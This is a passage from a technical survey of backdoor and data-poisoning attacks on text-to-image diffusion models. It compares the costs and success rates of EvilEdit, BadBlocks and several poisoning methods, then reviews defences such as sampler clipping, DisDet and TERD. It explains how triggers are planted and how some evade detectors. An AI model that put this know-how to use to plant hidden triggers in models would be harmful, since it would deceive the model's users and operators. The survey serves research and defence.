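SemBD also changes normal pictures more than EvilEdit does. Chen and colleagues gave the clean and backdoored models the same prompts and starting noise, then measured how different the pictures looked using LPIPS, a perceptual scale where 0 means identical. SemBD scored 0.33 and EvilEdit 0.19. SemBD's target prompts name several things instead of one, mainly to make the attack harder to detect.

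### Training a small part of the denoiser

EvilEdit and SemBD change only the key and value matrices, but both need a target that can be encoded from text or represented by a learned vector. Attackers who want to plant a particular picture still need to train the model on it, and researchers have recently tried to make this training more efficient.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, train only selected layers in the denoiser's upsampling blocks, the part of the U-Net that expands the coarse summary back to full size. That leaves 18 million parameters to train, out of 1,066 million in the whole system. They measured these costs on one A40 graphics card with 20,000 training examples:

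| Attack | Parameters changed | Memory | Time for one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| Rickrolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks uses 70% less memory and 81% less time than BadT2I, and it runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card with 12 GB of memory. However, two of the BadBlocks paper's comparisons are doubtful. The paper lists VillanDiffusion as changing all 1,066 million parameters, but VillanDiffusion's caption attack trains only small adapters and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The paper also lists 3.2 hours for Rickrolling, although Struppek and colleagues needed only about 100 seconds to plant a Rickrolling backdoor.

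The reported success rates were above 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, version 2.1 and a popular fine-tuned model, and FID rose by less than one point on 1.5 and fell on the other two. The copies of the target picture were recognisable but not exact, with a structural similarity to the target of 0.69 on 1.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Wu and colleagues also found that at poison rates below 10% the model had difficulty generating the target in high resolution, which they attributed to the limited capacity of a single block.

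Training more blocks did not reliably help and sometimes weakened the backdoor. Training only one type of layer within a block was not enough. Wu and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of the smallest combination that works. In one place they say that training the normalisation and transformer layers can plant the backdoor but somewhat reduces picture quality, and in another that an effective attack requires training at least the convolutional ResNet layers and the transformer layers.

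*STEDiff* (2026) presents STEBA, an attack that reduces the time and memory needed for backdoor training by focusing on certain parts of the network and certain denoising steps. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes, are concentrated in those parts during backdoor training, and only those steps matter much for planting the backdoor. The paper reports up to a 15-fold speed-up and 82% less graphics memory.

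### What each route costs and what it can draw

A backdoor can teach the model to draw something new if the attacker trains the denoiser's own weights to fit a chosen picture. If the training signal comes from a clean copy of the model, the backdoor can only redirect the trigger to something the copy already draws. A learned text vector is more flexible than redirection but more limited than retraining the denoiser, because it can closely match a new object only as far as the frozen denoiser can draw it.

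| Attack | Reported effort | Target | New images? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VillanDiffusion, caption trigger | 50,000 steps with small adapters | One chosen picture | Yes |
| BadT2I, pixel | 2,000 steps, under two hours on four A100 cards | A patch in the requested picture | Yes, the patch |
| BadT2I, object or style | 8,000 steps | A swapped object or another style | No |
| Textual Inversion | 4 to 6 pictures, 2,000 steps | One particular object | Close matches only |
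| DreamBooth | 4 to 6 pictures, 300 steps | One particular object | Yes, but it damages other prompts |
| EvilEdit | One second, no data | Anything a short phrase describes | No |
| EvilEdit with an image target | About five minutes, one picture | The subject of that picture | Close matches only |
| SemBD | 800 steps, 11 sentences | A scene with several things in it | No |
| BadBlocks | 1.4 hours per 20,000 examples | One chosen picture | Yes, but not exact copies |

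These figures come from different hardware and targets, but Wang and colleagues compared some of the attacks under the same conditions, with a zebra as the target. BadT2I took 12 hours and succeeded 47.5% of the time, the personalisation attack took 144 seconds and succeeded 69.8% of the time, and EvilEdit took one second and always succeeded. Fine-tuning the whole denoiser is therefore hard to justify for a target the model already knows, though an attacker who wants to insert an unfamiliar logo or face still has a reason to do it.

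All of these attacks target models with a U-Net, in which every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors directly from the text encoder. EvilEdit relies on this to calculate all the new matrices from one trigger vector and one target vector. In Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, the text vectors change from block to block as they mix with information from the picture. An attacker could still fine-tune these denoisers on captions with a trigger, but EvilEdit's one-second edit would need a different calculation for the later blocks.

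## Can poisoned training data plant the backdoor when the attacker does not control training?

Most of the attacks so far need an attacker who trains the model or edits its weights. An attacker who can only add doctored images and captions to someone else's dataset has a harder job, and researchers disagree about whether this can work at all. Chou and colleagues write in the VillanDiffusion paper that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models", because these models learn a score function rather than the data distribution. Several later papers report success with poisoned data and ordinary training.

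The disagreement mostly goes away if one separates noise triggers from prompt triggers.

### What the score function rules out

The score function, ∇ log q(x_t), gives the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable. A well-trained denoiser learns it indirectly, because the best possible noise prediction equals −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log q(x_t).

Suppose an attacker adds cat pictures to a set of faces until they make up 10% of it, and somebody else trains a model on the mixture. The model learns the score of the mixture and draws a cat about 10% of the time. Nothing in the data links the cats to a pattern in the starting noise, because the ordinary forward process turns both cats and faces into noise centred on zero. If the attacker stamps eyeglasses on the cats, the model will at best draw cats with eyeglasses, since the ordinary loss only teaches it to restore its training pictures.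 BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion create the link by changing the forward process and the loss, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

Captions are different because they are already an input to the network. A text-to-image model learns a separate score for each caption c, ∇ log q(x_t | c). If the dataset pairs captions containing a trigger with pictures of a cat, the ordinary loss teaches the model to draw cats for those captions. VillanDiffusion's caption attack works this way, but it gives clean and poisoned examples equal weight, as if half the dataset were poisoned. The open question for prompt triggers is how much poisoned data is enough when the attacker does not control training.

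### Pictures with the wrong caption

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, applied the BadNets recipe to diffusion models without touching the loss or the sampler. One of their datasets was ImageNette, which has ten classes of photographs. They took pictures from nine of the classes, stamped a pattern on them and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck", the name of the tenth. Then they trained Stable Diffusion on the whole set. With 10% of the data poisoned, they generated 1,000 pictures from the garbage truck prompt and sorted them with a classifier:

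| Output | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something else | 54% | 0.5% |
| A garbage truck | 19.4% | 26.1% |

Pictures for the other classes were as good as those of a normally trained model, with an FID of 22.88 against 22.91.

The 10% poison rate makes the attack look more efficient than it was. All the poisoned pictures were captioned as garbage trucks, and because the dataset had ten classes of similar size, they were about as numerous as the real pictures of garbage trucks. About half of the pictures with that caption therefore showed something else. A model that reproduced its training data would draw the wrong thing about half the time when prompted for a garbage truck, and this one did so 54% of the time.

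The 19.4% is more surprising, because no real garbage truck in the training data had the pattern on it. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. It increased when they raised the guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture. This would make sense if the model treats the pattern as part of what "garbage truck" means. At a poison rate of 1%, most of the outputs with the pattern still showed garbage trucks. Wrong objects became the majority at about 5%.

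This experiment shows that a model learns from poisoned pairs during ordinary training, but it did not produce a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the stamped pattern is never an input at generation time and everyone who asks for a garbage truck gets the bad pictures. An attacker could use a rare phrase as the caption instead. That should also take fewer poisoned pictures, since few clean pictures would have the phrase in their captions.

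Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use everyday words as the trigger. Adding "and a hand" to the prompt "an image of a banana" makes the model draw the attacker's picture, which can be unrelated to the prompt, such as a chessboard or a plain yellow square. They report success rates above 90% with only ten poisoned samples, and they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and Flux.

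Before training, Dai and colleagues alter the target picture slightly so that CLIP rates it as a good match for the poisoned prompt. This raised the similarity score from 0.18–0.26 to 0.67–0.83, far above the 0.31–0.34 of genuine pairs. They argue that the closer match makes the association easier to learn. It isn't obvious why it would, since the denoisers do not use CLIP's image encoder.

The ten-sample result does not apply to an outsider who poisons a dataset, because in this attack the attacker runs the fine-tuning. Each training step adds the average loss on a poisoned batch to the average loss on a clean batch, so the ten samples supply half of the training signal no matter how many clean pictures there are. The test of success is also lenient, since an output counts if it is closer to the target than to the clean model's picture. Each success rate comes from ten generated images.

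### Pictures that match their captions

A poisoned training pair is easy to spot when the caption doesn't match the picture, as when a yellow square is captioned as a banana and a hand. In clean-label poisoning, every picture matches its caption, so neither a person nor a program that compares the two finds anything wrong. But matching pairs also train the model to draw what the captions describe, which is a problem for the attacker.

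Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, get around this by spreading the target picture over many image-caption pairs. In their scenario, the attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it so that the attacker can sue the company. Their method, SilentBadDiffusion, splits the picture into about five elements and gives each a descriptive phrase. An image model then generates new scenes around each element, with captions that include its phrase. The attacker uses a copy detector to discard any new pictures that look too much like the original. The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases, which leads the trained model to put the elements back together.

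Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the ordinary way and repeated the attack for 20 target pictures per dataset. They counted an output as a copy if the detector gave it a similarity score above 0.5. When poisoned pictures made up 10% of a set of Pokémon drawings, 33% of outputs from the trigger prompt were copies. With Midjourney pictures as the targets and web photographs as the clean data, the figure was 48%.

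The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. On the Midjourney targets, success rose from 18% with version 1.1 to 48% with version 1.4, then fell to 45% with version 1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to a better ability to combine several things in one picture. These versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they trained, so the comparison provides little evidence about newer models.

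*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2026 CVPR paper, describes its method as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. However, SilentBadDiffusion had already used matching captions, and Pan and colleagues had tried a clean-label version of their attack, which stamped the pattern on outputs without changing what they showed. The 2026 method is new in combining almost invisible image noise with a trigger made of a synonym and a particular sentence structure.

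PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, gives an example in which the caption "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". The word "female" and the sentence structure are meant to activate the backdoor only together. To make the model require both, the attacker adds cover samples, which are clean pictures whose captions have only one of the two features. Cover samples reduced how often the word alone activated the backdoor from 80% to 2%, and how often the structure alone did from 87% to 5%.

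Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on 3,300 clean pictures, 50 poisoned ones and 300 cover samples. The poisoned pictures made up little more than 1% of the dataset, but the attacker also supplied the cover samples, which raised the attacker's share to almost 10%. Human judges put the attack's success rate at 97% on average over three targets, one of which replaced a person with a skeleton. Three people checked the 50 poisoned pairs, mixed with 150 clean ones, and marked every poisoned pair as consistent.

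It is hard to see how this attack can work as PaperNotes describes it. The attacker moves the latent of an innocent picture towards the latent of the target, but changes each number by at most 0.10, while the latents that the denoiser trains on have a typical size of about 1. The poisoned latent therefore still represents a woman on the phone, and the ordinary loss should teach the denoiser to draw slightly altered women. Here Chou and colleagues' argument about score functions does count against the attack. A change that was tiny in the pixels but large in the latent would make more sense, because the denoiser would then train on something close to a skeleton while people saw a woman. But PaperNotes reports a limit on the change to the latent. The success rates deserve some caution until somebody repeats the experiment.

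### How quickly clean data dilutes the poison

Wang and colleagues also measured what happens when the same poison goes into a larger dataset. They added an average of 118 poisoned pictures to between 5,000 and 60,000 clean ones. In separate runs they kept 10,000 clean pictures and used only part of the poison. These are the results of both experiments, sorted by the poison rate:

| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Outputs that were copies |
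| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.34% | 118 | 5,000 | 25.17% |
| 1.19% | 118 | 10,000 | 15.67% |
| 0.60% | 59 | 10,000 | 6.87% |
| 0.40% | 118 | 30,000 | 4.62% |
| 0.36% | 36 | 10,000 | 3.73% |
| 0.20% | 118 | 60,000 | 1.13% |
| 0.06% | 6 | 10,000 | 0% |

The attack's success depends on the proportion of training pictures that are poisoned rather than how many there are. For example, 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 worked about as well as 36 among 10,000.

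Whether a 1.13% success rate is enough depends on the attacker's aim. A copyright owner can run the trigger prompt hundreds of times and needs only one good copy to show a court. An attacker who wants to affect the images other people generate needs the backdoor to work within the first few tries, which it almost never would at this rate.

The clean pictures came from COYO-700M, a collection of roughly 700 million captioned images. Poisoning 0.2% of the full collection would take about 1.4 million pictures for a single target, with a success rate near 1%. This is a rough extrapolation from fine-tuning, and pretraining may behave differently. Repetition could help the attacker, since Pan and colleagues found that poisoning pictures with duplicates in the training set led to more wrong outputs. Removing duplicates before training would take away that advantage.

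The evidence for poisoning during pretraining is stronger for CLIP. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reviews work in which attackers inject a small number of poisoned samples into CLIP's large training sets. In principle, a backdoor planted this way could reach every image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. But these attacks target CLIP itself, and harming its ability to match images with captions does not necessarily make a generator draw a chosen picture.

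### Poisoning the pictures a model looks up

A retrieval-augmented diffusion model searches a database for pictures related to the prompt and passes them to the denoiser as extra guidance, so it doesn't have to store everything in its weights. An attacker who changes which pictures are retrieved can change the output without training the denoiser.

BadRDM, an attack presented at the ACL conference in 2026, poisons both the database and the retriever, the network that chooses images from it. The attacker adds images of the target to the database and trains the retriever to fetch them when the prompt contains the trigger. The attacker needs more access than for adding data alone, because the victim has to use the attacker's retriever.

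The JOB attack, from *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026), works in a black-box setting, without access to the system's internals. It adds a small number of pictures of the target class to the database and searches for a trigger that makes the retriever pick them. The search also checks that the final output shows the target. Without this check, the denoiser may receive a prompt for a dog together with pictures of cats. According to the paper, this kind of conflict weakened earlier attacks.

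A large database should protect a retrieval system less than a large training set protects an ordinary model, because the denoiser receives only the best matches. A few planted pictures can be enough for an attack if they rank first. But the operator can undo the attack by finding and deleting them, which is much easier than removing an association from a network's weights.

### Which datasets are at risk?

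Data poisoning is most plausible when someone fine-tunes a model on a small dataset from the internet. The Pokémon dataset has fewer than 900 pictures, so an attacker needs to poison only about 90 to reach a poisoning rate of 10%. An attacker who publishes the dataset can choose any rate, and then only the user's own checks can prevent the attack.

Those checks work best against mismatched pairs. A program that scores each picture against its caption would probably reject a plain yellow square labelled as a banana. Dai and colleagues' altered version would pass a filter that removes only low scores, but it scores so far above normal that an upper limit would catch it. According to PaperNotes, filters for unsafe images flagged all the poisoned pictures from two earlier mismatched attacks but none from the clean-label attack. Such filters would not help if the attacker's target were a harmless-looking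 logo.

Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) poisoned datasets with images that had logos worked into them, and models trained on the data then added the logos to images generated from ordinary prompts. An advertiser would prefer this to a backdoor because every user sees the logos.

Later training on clean data is another obstacle, but there is little evidence about its effect. Wang and colleagues measured success right after fine-tuning on the poisoned set, and a company that trains in several stages might weaken the backdoor before release. The earlier results for encoder backdoors suggest that the subject of the later training matters, since add-ons for drawing dogs weakened a backdoor on the word "dog" far more than unrelated add-ons did.

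Researchers planted all the backdoors in these studies, and none of the studies documents a real-world case. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that a training set still lists and host poisoned pictures there, but they only simulated this. They also cite Getty Images' lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, which is about copyright and does not involve poisoned data. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, since a model with a working backdoor would look normal to anyone who did not have the trigger.

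## How well do the attacks work, and what do the success figures leave out?

EvilEdit succeeded every time in its developers' main test, BadBlocks succeeded more than 99.8% of the time, and BadT2I swapped objects 66% to 73% of the time. Each figure comes from a different test, so they do not rank the attacks. EvilEdit had to produce a picture containing a zebra from one short prompt. BadBlocks had to reproduce one chosen picture, and its developers scored the copies for visual similarity using SSIM and LPIPS. When EvilEdit's developers tested BadT2I on their zebra target, its success rate fell to 47.5%.

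Studies also differ in how they count successes. CLIP scores how similar a picture is to a text, so researchers have to choose the score at which a picture counts as a success. Chen and Zhu avoid a single cutoff because the scores are not calibrated across prompts. *Awakening the Hydra*, which studies models carrying backdoors from several attackers at once, adapts its CLIP scoring to each model. Adapting the scoring is reasonable within one paper, but it makes the percentages harder to compare with those in other papers.

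The same paper uses human judges, who look at 100 pictures per model, with one judge per picture. If they count 90 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The paper then averages the success rates across attackers, usually eight, so seven backdoors that always work and one that never does would come out as 87.5%.

### Measures that fit only one kind of target

Mean squared error works when the target is one fixed picture. It gives absurd results for a class. Suppose the target is "horses", and at some pixel the horse pictures have mean μ and variance σ². If the model outputs the value x there, its expected squared error against a randomly chosen horse picture is

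(x − μ)² + σ²

A blurred average of all the horses, with every pixel at its class mean, has an expected mean squared error of σ², the pixel variance within the class. A sharp new horse drawn independently from the same class has an error of 2σ² on average, so a perfect result has twice the error of a blur. Styles and object swaps have the same problem because they have no single correct picture to compare with.

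Even for a fixed picture, the average error can hide how the backdoor behaves. A clean model has an error of about 0.24 against the hat image used in the BadDiffusion tests. A backdoored model that draws a perfect hat half the time and otherwise ignores the trigger would score 0.12. A model that always produces a faint blend of 29% hat and 71% something else would get the same score.

Lin and colleagues built their benchmark, BackdoorDM, to compare the attacks using a common set of tests. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and covers four defences as well as the nine attacks. They list the usual measures for each of their five kinds of target, then propose evaluating all five with a multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text.

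Such a judge is useful because evaluators can change the question to suit the target. They can measure specificity by asking whether a triggered picture contains a zebra or looks like a black-and-white photograph, and utility by asking whether a picture from a clean prompt shows what the prompt describes. An object swap also needs a check on the rest of the scene, because a model that drew a zebra on an empty background would pass the specificity test.

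Even when the same judge scores every attack, some targets are harder to produce than others, so a weak method can outscore a better one because its target is easier. In BadT2I's tests, for example, the corner patch appeared more reliably than any of the three styles.

### Short prompts and long ones

The prompts can matter more than any of this. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, ran four attacks on Stable Diffusion with two sets of prompts. The short ones were of the form "a photo of" followed by the trigger. The long ones came from 100 captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Two models, CLIP and GPT-4o, judged whether the target was there. These are the success rates without any defence:

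| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts: CLIP / GPT-4o | Long prompts: CLIP / GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling | An Oriya letter | 100% / 94% | 50% / 52% |
| Rickrolling | An Armenian letter | 100% / 99% | 67% / 59% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% / 53% | 43% / 39% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 100% / 97% | 50% / 41% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% / 100% | 30% / 42% |
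| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% / 100% | 21% / 42% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% / 100% | 2% / 5% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% / 100% | 0% / 1% |

EvilEdit drops from a tie for first place to last. Only the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte coffee" worked almost every time on both sets. VillanDiffusion's other two triggers did much worse, so even the ranking of methods depends on which trigger is used to represent each one.

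Chew and colleagues attribute the drop to competition among tokens for attention. The cross-attention weights at each position in the picture add up to one, so if M tokens receive equal shares, the trigger gets 1/M, and its share shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

That explanation can only be partial, because Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so the number of rows in the softmax never changes. A longer caption can dilute the trigger only if its real words attract more attention than the padding they replace. EvilEdit also has a weakness unrelated to shares of attention. Its formula fits the edit to particular trigger vectors, but CLIP's vectors for "beautiful cat" change with the words before it. When they change, the edit shifts them less fully towards the zebra.

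The long test changes the prompt's content as well as its length. In the examples that Chew and colleagues print, the trigger is added to the end of an unrelated caption. In one, "beautiful cat" follows a description of a person lying on a bed. A clean model might well leave out the cat. Without a count of how often it does, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the backdoor failing. A long prompt about a beautiful cat would be a fairer test of EvilEdit, and the attack would probably score higher on it.

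This problem matters less for VillanDiffusion, whose target replaces the whole picture instead of having to fit into the scene. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, likewise found that VillanDiffusion kept working when the words "kitty" and "latte" appeared in varied stories. The "kitty" example is weak evidence, though, because a clean model would also draw a cat. Papers should report the clean model's rate beside any success rate, but many leave it out.

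The two judges in the table mostly agree, but for Textual Inversion with "[V]" on long prompts, GPT-4o found twice as many successes as CLIP, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the pictures. This is surprising because in Chew and colleagues' check on 200 pictures, CLIP agreed with a panel of three people 99% of the time and GPT-4o 98.5%. But that check contained few of the borderline cases on which the judges differ, because its pictures came from models protected by the paper's own defence. Going by the paper's success rates, the target appeared in only about one in ten of them, so a judge that always answered "no target" would have agreed with the panel roughly 90% of the time.

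### What an average over clean prompts hides

Clean quality also depends on the prompts. In the same tests, the VillanDiffusion model with the "[V]" trigger had an FID of 79.92 on short clean prompts, by far the worst of the nine models. On long clean prompts its FID was 32.43, close to those of the other two VillanDiffusion models. A test using only long prompts, such as ordinary captions, would have missed most of the damage. The backdoor may affect short prompts because they resemble the triggered ones, although Chew and colleagues do not investigate this.

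Chen and Zhu argue against such averages in general in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*. Their main example is a Rickrolling encoder trained to produce black-and-white photographs when a prompt contains the trigger. With this encoder, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which doesn't contain the trigger, can produce a colour picture.

This would barely change the score on a standard test. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a black-and-white photograph, and the CLIP similarity for each of those prompts drops by 0.10, or about a third, the average over all prompts falls by 0.0001. Struppek and colleagues' clean scores for Rickrolling can therefore be correct while the encoder fails almost completely at one style.

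To find such damage, Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts close to the target, combining 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". Another 120 used the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". Their framework, SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift), makes two measurements on each prompt x. The first is how far the backdoor has moved the prompt's embedding:

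SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

Here f_clean and f_bd are the clean and backdoored encoders, and a score of 0 means that the embedding still points in the same direction. The second measurement concerns the pictures. Both models draw the prompt from the same random seed, and a clean CLIP model scores how well each picture matches it:

Δs(x) = s(x, I_bd) − s(x, I_clean)

A negative value means that the backdoored model followed the prompt less well.

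| Target of the backdoor | Average drift near the target, relative to neutral prompts | Change in CLIP similarity near the target, compared with neutral prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | Significantly worse (t = −3.61, p < 0.001) |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times | No test reported |
| Dog | 1.50 times | No significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83) |

The drift ratios are large partly because the neutral prompts hardly drifted. The picture scores better reflect what a user would notice. Chen and Zhu stress a drop of 0.10, or 33.4%, but this is the loss in the worst cases, not the average. If the test used all 120 prompts in each group, a t of −3.61 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a random black-and-white prompt would lose more than a random neutral one about 63% of the time. Black-and-white prompts do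 suffer more damage overall, but many still work about as well as neutral ones.

Chen and Zhu's results do not support their claim that, for the dog backdoor, severe failures remain among the worst-affected prompts. At the 5% mark, dog prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated prompts lost 0.023. At the 1% mark, unrelated prompts did slightly worse than dog prompts, but with 120 prompts in a group, that mark depends on one or two of them.

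### Why the damage gathers near the target

Chen and Zhu argue that the backdoor and utility losses together leave the target itself almost where it was, while prompts close to it have to shift to make room for the triggered ones. They write the drift at a small distance δ from the target x₀ as

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

where Δf is the backdoored embedding minus the clean one. The matrix J describes how quickly the drift changes as the wording moves away from the target. If J is large, replacing "grayscale" with "monochrome" can change the drift a great deal, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

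They tested this by making such replacements. Small changes of wording altered the drift more near the black-and-white target than among neutral prompts, and a larger share of the variation lay along two directions. This would explain why styles are affected more than objects. Dog prompts occupy a smaller region, whereas "black and white" probably adds a similar direction to the embedding of a cat, a bridge or a cake, so a distortion along that direction affects all of them.

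This account fits poorly with the paper's leading example of failure, "black and white photo". That phrase is the target's own wording, so if the account is right, it should be among the phrases that move least. The account fits better with an experiment on a backdoored image classifier, where the target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, and other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets did.

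A simpler reason may be that nothing in Rickrolling's training specifically protects the target phrase. The utility loss uses ordinary captions, few of which mention black-and-white photographs. If this is the reason, an attacker could reduce the damage by adding captions that do, much as BadT2I protected prompts containing fragments of its trigger.

### Is clean behaviour preserved after all?

Without the trigger, a backdoored model still behaves normally on most prompts. In Chen and Zhu's tests, images from neutral prompts stayed close to normal, which agrees with the earlier measurements on Rickrolling. But a prompt close to a style target can produce the wrong picture even if the user never types the trigger, and that user might blame the model rather than suspect a backdoor.

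It is less certain how much of this damage comes from the backdoor. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder for comparison, but they tested it on general prompts rather than the same black-and-white prompts. Struppek and colleagues' control encoders lost as much general quality as the backdoored ones, so fine-tuning alone could also cause some of the loss on black-and-white prompts.

The result also does not extend to every backdoor in the text encoder. With Textual Inversion, which learns one new vector and leaves the encoder's other weights unchanged, the scores for black-and-white prompts stayed near zero apart from a few outliers. Nightshade, a poisoning method that teaches a model to confuse ordinary concepts, did cause losses near its target. After Chen and Zhu used it to train a model on 100 mislabelled pictures of pets, the images generated from prompts about cats matched those prompts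 less well.

They did not test attacks on the denoiser, but local damage is not limited to encoders. EvilEdit had to whitelist "cat" to protect it from a backdoor on "beautiful cat", and DreamBooth left models that could hardly generate a fridge. So a test of clean behaviour should include prompts close to the trigger and prompts close to the target. An attacker can easily write that test, but a user who doesn't know the trigger or the target has to search for them.

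## Can a defender detect the trigger or remove the backdoor?

A defender can often detect a backdoor of a familiar kind. However, most published defences scored well in their developers' tests but did worse when another group tried different triggers.

### Clipping the picture at every step

The easiest defence against noise triggers is a setting in the sampler. At each step, the software can estimate the finished picture from the current noise prediction and move any pixel value outside the range −1 to 1 to the nearest limit. Chou and colleagues tried this against BadDiffusion in 2022. The attacker's target image mostly disappeared, and pictures from clean noise were about as good as before.

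BadDiffusion's formulas suggest why. The implied picture is the noisy image minus the predicted noise, divided by √ᾱ_t. The backdoored network's output contains only about half of the trigger. The other half stays in the implied picture, and the division magnifies it. With target y and trigger r, the implied picture is roughly

y + r · (1 − √ᾱ_t)² / (2√ᾱ_t)

At the start of generation, √ᾱ_t is about 0.006, so the trigger appears in the implied picture at about 80 times its normal strength, and clipping removes almost all of it. The trigger then fades from the noise much faster than it did in training. By this calculation, it has dropped to about a fifth of its initial strength after the first 200 of 1,000 steps, but the backdoor requires 96% at that point.

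VillanDiffusion's version for ODE samplers puts nearly the whole trigger into the network's output. The implied picture is then about y − r · (1 − √ᾱ_t), which differs from the target y by at most the trigger r, so clipping removes little. Chou and colleagues found in 2023 that, with most ODE samplers, the target still appeared after clipping and the clean pictures got worse, which fits this explanation.

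Clipping requires control of the sampler but no assumptions about the trigger's shape. It also requires a known range of valid values, which exists for pixels but not for Stable Diffusion's latents.

### Checking the starting noise

*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) inspects the noise before generation starts. It sorts the noise values into a 50-bin histogram and compares it with the histogram of clean Gaussian noise using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It raises an alarm if the divergence is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise.

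The threshold was 0.067 on CIFAR-10, where TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 and BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. Scores were similar on CelebA faces, but the threshold was 0.016 because CelebA's histogram of 12,288 numbers varies less than CIFAR-10's histogram of 3,072. The test detected every triggered input and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean ones.

DisDet needs no access to the model and takes almost no compute. It uses a histogram of the noise values, which ignores their positions, so it assumes that the trigger changes the overall mix of values. Sui and colleagues found that triggers trained to evade the test passed it nearly every time. A defender who can inspect the noise can also usually replace it with fresh noise, which removes any trigger without a test, so the check is useful mainly for software that has to accept starting noise from somebody else.

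### Recovering the trigger from the model

Someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered input to inspect, so Elijah (An et al., 2023) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. When the trigger is added to the starting noise, a network backdoored by BadDiffusion outputs the noise ε plus about half of the trigger at the first step of generation. Averaging over many draws cancels out ε, leaving about half of the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern r that shifts the average output by 0.5 · r when added to the noise. It then generates images with the recovered pattern and flags the model if they are nearly identical.

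The factor 0.5 is correct for BadDiffusion, although later papers call it a guess. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, give the value as 1, apparently because they confuse α_t, which belongs to a single step, with the product ᾱ_t. For other attacks, the factor should instead be 0 for TrojDiff, whose network learns to output plain ε, and about 1 for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers. Comparing pictures also fails when the target is a varied class, such as horses.

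TERD works without knowing this factor. Mo and colleagues first write all three attacks in one form:

x_t = a(t) · x_0 + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

Here x_0 is the attacker's target. The weights a and b follow from the model's noise schedule, which the defender knows. The attacker chooses c, which rises from 0 to 1. In each attack, the network learns to output the usual answer plus some multiple d(t) of the trigger. Suppose the defender adds the same trigger to two different draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, to get the inputs x₁ and x₂. Subtracting the noise from each output leaves d(t) · r both times, so the difference between the two results is zero:

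[ε_θ(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x₂, t) − ε₂] = 0

TERD searches for the r that brings the left side closest to zero. A small reward for larger patterns keeps the search from settling on r = 0.

The defender doesn't know the target x_0 either. At the noisiest steps, x_0 has a weight close to zero, so the first 3,000 rounds of the search use random noise in its place. In another 1,000 rounds, TERD refines the result by running the model for 10 steps from the current guess at the trigger and using the resulting picture as x_0.

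To decide whether a model has a backdoor, TERD computes the KL divergence between clean noise and noise centred on the recovered pattern. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence at position i is r_i²/2, where r_i is the pattern's value there. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the average of these divergences, while a small patch raises their variance. TERD flags a model if either the average or the variance is more than three standard deviations above its mean for clean models.

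Mo and colleagues say that the search ends close to zero on a clean model, but their theory does not quite explain why. At the noisiest steps, an ideal clean denoiser would treat any added pattern as noise, so the equation above would hold for every r. The difference between clean and backdoored models is therefore an experimental finding.

In experiments, TERD correctly classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and it made no errors on larger face models, including a latent diffusion model. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train such a model.

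### What happened with harder triggers

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) builds on Elijah's idea but measures the trigger's shift at many steps instead of one. The size of the shift depends on the noise schedule and the attack, not on the trigger. If the defender doesn't know the attack, they can plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and measure the shift there.

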